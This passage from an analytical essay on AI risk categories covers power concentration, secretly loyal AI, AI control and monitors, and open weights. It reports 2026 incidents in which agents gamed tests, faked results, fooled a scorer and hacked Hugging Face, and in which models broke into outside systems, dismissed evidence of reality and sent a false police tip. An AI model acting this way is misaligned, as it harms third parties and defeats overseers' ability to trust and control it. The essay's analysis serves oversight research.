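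But a fair bargain over space may already be getting harder to reach, because a country that expects to win has less reason to promise its rivals a share. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

### If nobody can solve alignment in time

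In a forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, a commenter called Greg objected that nobody had shown that superintelligence could be aligned, even in principle. Greg put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent if anyone builds superintelligence. Greg argued that work on income or space law would then almost certainly be wasted, because people would no longer be in charge.

Moorhouse agreed that someone so pessimistic should focus mainly on takeover. But he denied that a danger deserves all the effort just because it could ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin the wedding, but the couple don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Greg thought a better comparison was a couple, one of whom is about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers expect to be fatal.

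Moorhouse then compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Other things being equal, the pessimist should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as the optimist does. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which the pessimist thinks is 40 per cent likely and the optimist 99 per cent likely, so the pessimist should consider it about 0.4 times as important as the optimist does. For Greg, who puts the chance of takeover at 90 per cent, the figure is about 0.1, which makes other work much less important but not worthless.

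Greg's argument also gives little support to a plan that relies on alignment research, because that research would be wasted too if alignment is impossible. Greg wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which would require early political work to secure treaties, inspectors and public support.

Evidence about how reliable safeguards must be, and how reliable they are, could narrow the disagreement. Greg thinks that superintelligence would need "13 9s" of safety, or a failure rate of one in ten trillion. Another commenter thought that one or two nines might be enough, because an AI system would probably get only hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, and developers who caught it once could learn how to stop it. But a safeguard with two nines, which works 99 per cent of the time, would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 independent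 chances, so this argument depends on catching an early attempt and fixing the cause. Developers can test whether a fix for one model's bad behaviour still works on more capable models. If such fixes repeatedly fail as models improve, Greg's position becomes much stronger.

### If early rules turn out to be bad ones

Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology may write bad laws, and if early rules tend to last, the mistakes will last too. The forum commenter klevanoff warned that badly planned early action can make later correction harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that planners in 1925 could not have foreseen exactly what a century of technology would bring. They also oppose giving AI systems as many rights as possible, partly because some rights could help those systems take control.

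They favour agreements that take effect only if some event occurs. For instance, limits on taking resources in space could begin once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for government policy, similarly aims to keep as many future choices open as possible, at an expected cost in taxpayers' money. This approach makes early mistakes less damaging, but conditional agreements work only if people notice the triggering event in time. Greg objected that a dangerous AI system might already have escaped by the time anyone confirmed that it existed. That is a serious problem for rules about sudden takeovers, but not for rules about the space economy, whose growth would be hard to hide.

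History could help settle how dangerous early rules are. Researchers could look at early laws on satellites, the internet and genetic engineering, count how many turned out to be harmful, and measure how long those took to change. They would also need to count the harms that grew while governments waited. Governments should hold back if bad rules usually lasted for decades and waiting did little damage, but early action would be safer if bad rules were usually easy to amend.

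### If there are too few people to do everything

Even if every problem deserves early work, there may not be enough people to do it. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises strategy researchers to assume that a question about the later stages of AI can wait unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. It applies this advice to the alignment of superintelligence as well as to space and AI welfare, but supports continued work on the dangers of nearer-term systems. A shortage of researchers therefore doesn't justify doing all the alignment work now and all the political work later.

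Less urgent questions can still deserve some work, because each extra hour usually achieves less as more people work on a problem. If the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total already spent, a question on which work done now keeps 6 per cent of its value should get about six hours for every 100 spent on an equally important question that cannot wait. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill said that the impact of early foundational work on misalignment was one reason he was now working on other neglected problems. That is some evidence for starting early, though people are more likely to remember early research that succeeded than early research that led nowhere.

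How much of this work can wait depends on the order in which AI gains different abilities. If it becomes good at policy and strategy well before it can transform armies and economies, people will be able to leave most detailed questions to it. But they will need many of the answers before AI can help much if it first becomes good at hacking, engineering and persuasion. So far the evidence points towards the second order. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Expert reviewers had by then rejected the first papers that AI agents produced in Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research.

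## Whether defences against the two threats concentrate power

Of the problems that cannot wait for better AI, seizures of power perhaps most deserve planners' time, but DeepMind's safety plan has no clear place for them. In it, Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately causing harm "against the intent of the developer". Suppose the head of an AI company tells its best system to help take over a country, and the system does so. If the head speaks for the company, nobody has acted against the developer's intent. The same is true if a president uses the system this way with the company's approval.

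DeepMind's other three areas don't cover the case either. The system is not misaligned, because it is doing what its developer wants, and it has not made a mistake. Structural risks are harms that nobody intends, so they don't include a deliberate plot. The plan does come close to the problem. Under misuse, Shah and colleagues note that a bad actor who can automate work depends less on other people, so AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it. Their examples of structural risk also include dictatorships that become harder to remove. They present the four areas as incomplete, so omitting this case doesn't contradict their plan.

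### Misuse, a third threat, or both

Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse covers anyone who intentionally uses AI to cause harm, so on paper it includes a coup by an AI company.

The developer operates most of the defences against misuse. It trains the model to refuse, runs the monitoring, chooses the vetted users and guards the weights. These measures can stop a stranger or a junior employee, but a chief executive with enough control over the company could have engineers train the refusals away, switch off the monitoring and approve any user. Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences they need. By that rule, planners have to treat a developer's seizure of power as a third threat, even though it is misuse by the ordinary definition.

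Some people doubt that it helps to separate human takeovers from AI takeovers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, reports two of their objections in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about an article she wrote for 80,000 Hours. One is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the two kinds would be hard to tell apart at the time. The other is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future is lost either way.

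Even if both complaints are right, the distinction matters beforehand, because better alignment training does nothing to stop a person the AI obeys. Each danger can also increase the other. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and secrets, and may have dismissed the officials who could have noticed that it was misaligned. A human coup could therefore lead to an AI takeover.

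### Ruling without many helpers

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, points out that power is still fairly widely spread. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies. Even the richest country earns no more than about a quarter of global income, and the largest company earns less than 1 per cent. One reason is that nobody can rule alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to close the parliament and officials to carry on as if nothing had happened, and any of them might refuse or warn others.

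A plot is less likely to succeed when it depends on many people who could refuse. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12 per cent, since 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12. If the plotters replace 15 of the commanders with AI systems that always obey, the chance rises to about 59 per cent, since 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but replacing some of them still leaves fewer people who could expose the plot.

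Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) built on this point in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. They argued that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy, and described three changes that would make this easier.

A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, so that he no longer needed human support. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them. For example, a military robot might pass every security test, enter army service, and then take part in a coup on behalf of the people who trained it. Finally, a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to systems better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They could use these abilities to gain power step by step until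 nobody could stop them.

A small group might also take control without a visible coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which America still holds elections, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that in Hadshar's scenario somebody is deliberately in charge.

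The three changes in the coups report are a problem for the two-part model because defences against its two threats could contribute to two of them. The first change depends on AI that reliably obeys its owner, which many alignment researchers are trying to build. The third depends on only a few people having access to the strongest systems, and restricting access is also a standard way to prevent misuse.

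### Torges's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November, Torges (2026) estimated a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. By control he means that the group can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove the group from power. He left out cases in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

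The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold should put the risk from these scenarios at about 12 per cent.

Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. Torges considers them less likely because the company's government can notice its growing power and is strong enough to step in. Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the total. The two most likely are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which he puts at 2 to 10 per cent, and that an elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. He also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which earlier work had not covered.

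Torges based these figures on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. He got the total by adding the midpoints of wide ranges. Almost every route depends on his estimate of a 70 per cent chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge to dominate all the others. If that chance were 35 per cent and nothing else changed, the total would fall to roughly 12 per cent.

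His reasons may be more useful than his numbers. If governments are the main check on AI companies, an alliance between the two is especially dangerous because it removes that check. A safety policy that reserved the best models for one company and the national security agencies would already create much of that alliance.

### Does alignment make misuse easier?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) begins with an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what some group of people want, so they could use it to disempower everyone else. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that an aligned one could do so on its owner's behalf.

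They don't think that alignment leads to misuse by definition, because much depends on whose wishes the AI serves. If it gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, it would leave nobody out. In practice, however, someone who controls the system can remove this protection by retraining it with the same methods that aligned it.

The main reason to expect a tradeoff is that plotters need reliable tools. A plan might have 50 steps and fail if any one of them goes wrong. A system that carries out each step as its user wishes 95 per cent of the time would complete that plan only about 8 per cent of the time, because 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.08. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A hospital needs the same reliability for a long series of harmless tasks, so engineers cannot simply leave it out.

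Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two kinds of alignment method. In the more common kind, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent misuse, but users often find ways around it, and a little further training can remove it. The model is then still helpful and honest to whoever gives it orders. The inventors of constitutional AI, a version in which an AI supplies the ratings, conceded that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

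The other kind is representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the patterns of activity inside it. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but also to do the opposite.

These methods require different levels of access to the model. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Retraining requires permission to adjust the model, and representation engineering requires access to its inner workings, which for a closed model usually means working for the developer. The developer's own staff therefore have the most ways to redirect such a system, but DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves them out.

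Safety research also commonly aims for corrigibility, the ability of people to correct a system after they have built it. This is valuable if the system has learned the wrong goal, but it also means that a dictator who takes over the company can change the system to suit himself.

### Methods that might avoid the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard robustness as the best technical candidate. Robustness researchers try to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it. This need not give anyone a new way to choose the system's goals. But if developers gave a perfectly robust system bad goals, nobody could easily redirect it.

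They also see promise in AI control, the monitoring and limits on access that make up DeepMind's second line of defence. Developers could combine these measures with more information about who is using which system and how. Other possibilities are systems with goals limited in time and scope, and systems that serve a much wider group than their owners. They call for research on "worst-case AI safety", which would make a takeover less likely without giving people fine-grained control over what an AI does.

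Robustness and control seem more useful against criminal customers than against developers, because a developer decides which goals to make robust and runs the monitors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore emphasise government action. They favour risk assessments by outsiders with full access to the system, clear legal liability, customer identity checks, and measures to slow the race between developers. They expect these to reduce both misalignment and misuse. They also want tests before release to cover what the designers, or thieves who steal the weights, could do with a model.

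None of this means that alignment research does more harm than good, and they say so. Torges's estimate allows a rough comparison of the dangers. Suppose that alignment research moves ten percentage points of probability from futures with misaligned superintelligence to futures with aligned superintelligence. At Torges's 23 per cent, this adds 2.3 points to the risk that a small group takes control. If the two kinds of takeover are equally bad, the research is worthwhile as long as a misaligned superintelligence would take over more than 23 per cent of the time. Most people who worry about misalignment put the figure far higher. But success in alignment does make protection against the AI's owners more necessary.

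### Control against distribution

Restricting access creates a more direct conflict between stopping attackers and keeping power dispersed. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak contrasts two policy directions. Control includes limiting the best models to governments or trusted parties, keeping research secret and restricting open models. Distribution means wide access to AI and more openness about how governments and laboratories use it. Control hinders attackers but leaves the strongest systems with a few people. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well, and wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks.

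The right balance differs from one danger to another. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Software companies now neglect security partly because programmers who fix flaws aren't adding features that customers will pay for. Cheap AI programmers would make it easier to do both. A small hospital that can't afford night staff to watch its network could use AI agents instead. He therefore thinks policymakers should put at least as much effort into getting these tools to defenders as into blocking attackers.

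Barak is less sure about biological weapons. The need for materials and equipment as well as advice helps the defence, but some attackers may mainly lack information. He supports models that refuse to give such advice as a way to "buy time", but he doubts that refusals will work forever, because open models keep improving. He wants governments to use the time to detect outbreaks earlier, speed up vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

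Measures against misalignment can concentrate power too. An international pause in AI development might give researchers time to make systems safer, but inspectors might need very intrusive powers to enforce it. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the position of countries that had already tested a bomb. Barak nevertheless wants research on how to verify a pause, and notes that one detailed proposal for slowing AI also calls for full openness about research and wide access.

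### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights distributes control over it most widely, because anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify it. A terrorist can train away the model's refusals and use it without any company monitoring them, and the developer cannot withdraw it. But independent researchers can study the model, and no company or ministry can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party that relies on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure how publishing weights would affect the overall risk, but they expect that in some realistic situations it would reduce one of the two threats and increase the other.

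Publishing a model's weights spreads power, but not evenly. A citizen with a laptop and a government with a million advanced chips might have the same model, but the government can run far more copies of it. Companies can also publish one model and keep a stronger one for themselves. Publication therefore offers some protection against a monopoly on ordinary AI, but much less against the exclusive access to superhuman abilities that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

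A single successful biological attack could do enormous harm even if the attacker has only modest computers. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models well below the danger thresholds and weakest for models that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. For models in between, much depends on whether defenders have used the time gained through restrictions.

### Restricted release

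A company can instead limit a dangerous model to selected users. If its new model can break into well-defended computer systems, as OpenAI concluded that Astra could with suitable tools, the company might first offer it to software makers, banks and security agencies, so that they can find and repair their weaknesses before criminals have anything as good. This is sensible, but a security agency that receives the model to protect the power grid could also use it to break into the phones of opposition politicians, and journalists who might have exposed this would have weaker tools.

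Barak objects to restricting powerful models to national security and research inside AI companies, which he points out are the most sensitive uses. He argues that if a system is reliable enough to work for an army or train its successor, its makers should also be able to release it safely to the public. Failures can go unnoticed in closed settings, whereas a public product has millions of users and independent critics who can find them.

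The argument works better for misalignment than for misuse. A model that an army can trust completely might serve a poisoner just as reliably. Barak recognises that a product with a billion users gives attackers more opportunities, and he relies partly on deterrence. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal from an American model may as well try it, but will be more cautious if the attempt could expose the whole operation.

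Such monitoring requires companies to keep some record of what people do, which creates another source of power over those people. Barak suggests that only AI monitors have access to the records, under strict rules on what they may report and how long they may keep the data. Users would still need a way to check that the company was following the rules. Barak works for OpenAI, which profits from wide access.

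The danger of restricted release depends heavily on its terms. A six-month restriction that gives courts, auditors and several rival companies access would concentrate power much less than an indefinite one that favours a single ministry. The coups report likewise recommends sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties. Adding users makes leaks and misuse more likely, but each user can also notice what the others are doing.

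### Models that refuse to help

One remedy is to design AI systems to refuse some orders, as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If such refusals were reliable, a ruler would gain much less by replacing his officials with AI.

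Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on a model's character to achieve it is "doomed to fail". He doesn't want AI systems to have the independence they would need to stop a coup. He believes Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance improved civil liberties in the United States, but he would not want an AI system to leak secrets on its own judgement. He considers it undemocratic for companies to build systems that could do so.

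He also doubts that a model would know enough to judge. An official who receives a strange order can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but a model on a secure military network has only the information its operators give it. Armed forces will also want systems that follow clear rules, so they will press developers for versions that refuse less often. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs see the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over the company's limits on military use as a warning shot for this kind of risk.

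These objections count more against AI systems that intervene than against those that decline. A model needs less independence to refuse to draft an order cancelling an election than to leak the order. But refusal protects the public only while someone honest controls the training. The people who hold the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and a model with a secret loyalty might refuse everyone except whoever it secretly serves. Even refusal therefore depends on oversight, and the coups report recommends that outsiders check systems for such loyalties.

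### Public oversight and wider access

Barak would put more effort into oversight. He worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax inspectors who would never leak, resign or object if a government sent them after its opponents. Existing laws were not written for automation on this scale. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than presidents and ministries, so they may be unable to restrain a government that acts as fast as its AI systems do.

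AI could also help the overseers. People can hide wrongdoing from a human auditor by producing more documents than the auditor can read, but an AI auditor could read them all. An agency could erase the AI's memory after each inspection, so it might be safe to show it more classified material than a human inspector would see. Barak doubts a model's moral judgement because its knowledge is narrow and it follows rules predictably, but these features are advantages in a monitor.

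An AI auditor adds little protection if the president appoints and dismisses the person who reads its reports. Legislators and courts would need their own AI systems, preferably from a different supplier, and the legal power to act on what they find. The coups report similarly recommends that government as a whole buy the AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect all of them.

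Barak also wants journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI, so that they can investigate the government and make themselves heard. Wider access helps expose a plot, though people who discover one still need elections, courts or the ability to strike to stop it. Such access should be most useful against an elected leader who conspires with a company, because that plan depends on other institutions not finding out until it is too late.

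Oversight and wider access at home would do little about an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, which is one of Torges's two largest routes. The autocracy's ruler already faces few checks and could catch up by stealing model weights and research secrets. Preventing that theft requires strong security around the most capable models. Companies can secure a model and still let customers use it, since customers can send it requests without being able to copy it. But a company that holds the only copy can refuse customers, and can always use the model itself.

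## What the record to 2026 shows about which harms occur

Most arguments about misalignment, misuse and rival categories of harm concern harms that people expect. By December 2026, the record of harms that had already happened included clear cases of both misaligned AI and misuse, along with mistakes, layoffs and misleading campaign advertisements that fit the two categories poorly or not at all.

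### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent must break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited, which nobody had noticed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

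Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents came to use it as a message board. Within hours they could produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had never put such a check in place, as far as the investigators could tell. The agents therefore tried to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

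The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. When it began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, which would not be expected if each agent were simply pursuing its own score. At least 96 transcripts contained results that an agent had faked. These were small trials, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company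 had never intended to release.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

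Throughout this episode the model wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out whether that belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

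Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases that the company judged much less serious than the earlier break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact". Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a form they should have left alone, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described most of the cases as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

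In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, and the model used a Philadelphia police form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic noticed it on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found that their website had marked it as spam. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

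### Misaligned, mistaken or badly supervised?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned by DeepMind's test, which depends on whether a system knew that it would cause harm. The police tip looks more like a mistake. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content. The model's instructions had forbidden logging in and making purchases but had not mentioned forms.

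Other cases fall in between. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 understood that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests a reckless mistake more than defiance. Mythos 5 had better evidence and explained it away, so it is hard to say what it knew.

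People made mistakes too. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, and Anthropic ran tests that an outside partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Shah and colleagues had expected testing to catch most such errors, but in these cases the errors were in the testing itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience without any faulty connection. Its test of Mythos 5 was a precaution against misuse, but it gave the model an opportunity to cause harm by itself. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting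 incident* (2026).

### Misuse that one company caught

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Most of these are misuse in the ordinary sense, but distillation is a less obvious fit because it harms Anthropic's business more directly than it harms the public.

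The best documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006. Its methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking it to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators used Claude to find targets, run email phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rewrote any that had been detected. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

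In this case people chose the targets and the AI worked for them, which fits the misuse half of the two-part model. How much the AI added is less clear, since state spies could break into email accounts before they had Claude. The main change seems to have been speed. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise malicious software, and automated rewriting of the software now gives them much less. AI may make a bigger difference to weaker attackers. Anthropic reports that an activist with stolen access keys and several individual criminals each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is the company's own judgement, made without a comparison group of similar attackers who lacked AI.

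Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so nobody can use the report to work out how common misuse is. The company also sees only what people do with its own models, so the report misses anyone who runs a downloaded open model on a private computer. Only one case, of distillation, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company attributes this to their stronger safeguards, and it may be right, but attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough.

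### Jobs and election advertising

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 from the month before, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month, or about a third of one per cent of the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month for all reasons.

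Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. An unemployment rate reflects everything that affects the labour market, including interest rates, trade and immigration, and it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. AI can also create jobs while it destroys others. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. Unemployment could therefore be 4.0 per cent even if AI had changed many people's lives.

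Goldman's count has a different weakness, because it relies on what employers say. A company that overhired may blame AI because that sounds modern, and another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that firms decide not to fill, which Drago and Laine expect to be the first sign of automation. Researchers would learn more by comparing occupations that AI can do with similar ones that it cannot, before and after the tools arrive. The 2024 study of online job advertisements that Hazra and colleagues cite did roughly that, but only for freelance work.

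Nieman Lab's November 2026 article *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, which cites Poynter, put spending on such advertisements in that month's midterm elections at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. This shows that campaigns adopted the technology quickly, but it is little evidence of how the advertisements affected the elections. The money went to promoting them, and campaigns would otherwise have spent much of it on ordinary advertisements. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while one fabricated a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, according to an October article in Fortune. Most people would consider the fabricated monologue misuse, but not the substitute footage. To find out whether either kind of advertisement changed votes, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see it.

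If AI is causing these harms, they mostly fall outside both halves of the two-part model. There is too little evidence to tell whether they are already larger than the harms from misuse and misalignment, or to conclude that they are small.

### Did competition contribute?

Critics who stress structural risk would expect commercial pressure to have contributed to some of these incidents, as it did to the disabling of the brake on Uber's test car. The published investigations do not establish this. Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, on topics including the models involved, their instructions and their reasoning. None concerned deadlines or rivals. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, where an investigator would look for signs of haste.

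Anthropic investigated its four incidents and found errors in the test set-up and two faults in the models, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. The company was investigating itself, but it has since agreed to let METR, where two of the Hugging Face investigators work, study the incidents for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, so METR could find out why the checks failed as well as what the models did.

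The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders examine how training and deployment conditions produced the worst of them. But needing a company's permission can influence what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. Plane crash investigators can usually demand evidence by law, and without similar powers nobody may be able to settle the question of competition.

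### What small incidents reveal about large ones

No catastrophe of the kind early planners feared has happened, and a record without one says surprisingly little about the risk. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by late 2026 people had used such systems widely for four years. Suppose that each year carried the same independent chance *p* of a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all four is then

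(1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>,

which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.53. By the usual statistical standard, four quiet years rule out only an annual risk above 53 per cent. There are much better reasons to think that the risk was lower than that, but they come from knowledge of what the models could do. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, whereas the systems people fear most are more capable than any in the record.

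Even the rate of small incidents depends on what one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins as serious as its four known ones, which took place over seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to warrant further review. In the British institute's test, which counted a wider range of actions, about one run in five went wrong. Neither figure gives the rate under the conditions that future systems will meet, which is the rate a planner needs.

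Some incidents also go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. In a trial, new monitors that read a model's reasoning failed to flag the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect. It should prevent harm, and the blocked attempts will also be useful evidence.

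A record of small incidents can test particular steps in an argument about catastrophe. Many people once doubted that AI systems would attack outsiders without being told to, or organise themselves in large numbers to do it, and both have now happened. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the immediate task, and OpenAI's agents put days of effort into passing a test. Shah and colleagues were least sure that a system would learn a harmful long-term goal and hide it, and these incidents do not show that this has happened.

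Observers also disagree about whether there will be more warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan were reassured by how badly the agents hid their tracks. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Developers could help settle this by measuring whether more capable models leave fewer traces when they misbehave. If they do, a fall in reported incidents could mean either that models are misbehaving less or that they are hiding it better.

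### Which risks carry duties

Recent lists of AI risks have more categories than the two-part model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Its organisational category covers careless institutions, so it could include a misconfigured test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliability as well as loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

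In January 2026, the head of Anthropic published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out to map the risks of what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The essay separates AI that acts on its own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption and indirect effects. The category for seizing power includes the case that DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out.

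The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to act on the risks it lists, whereas a list alone imposes no obligations. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with EU law. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires them to test for four risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report serious incidents. The four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

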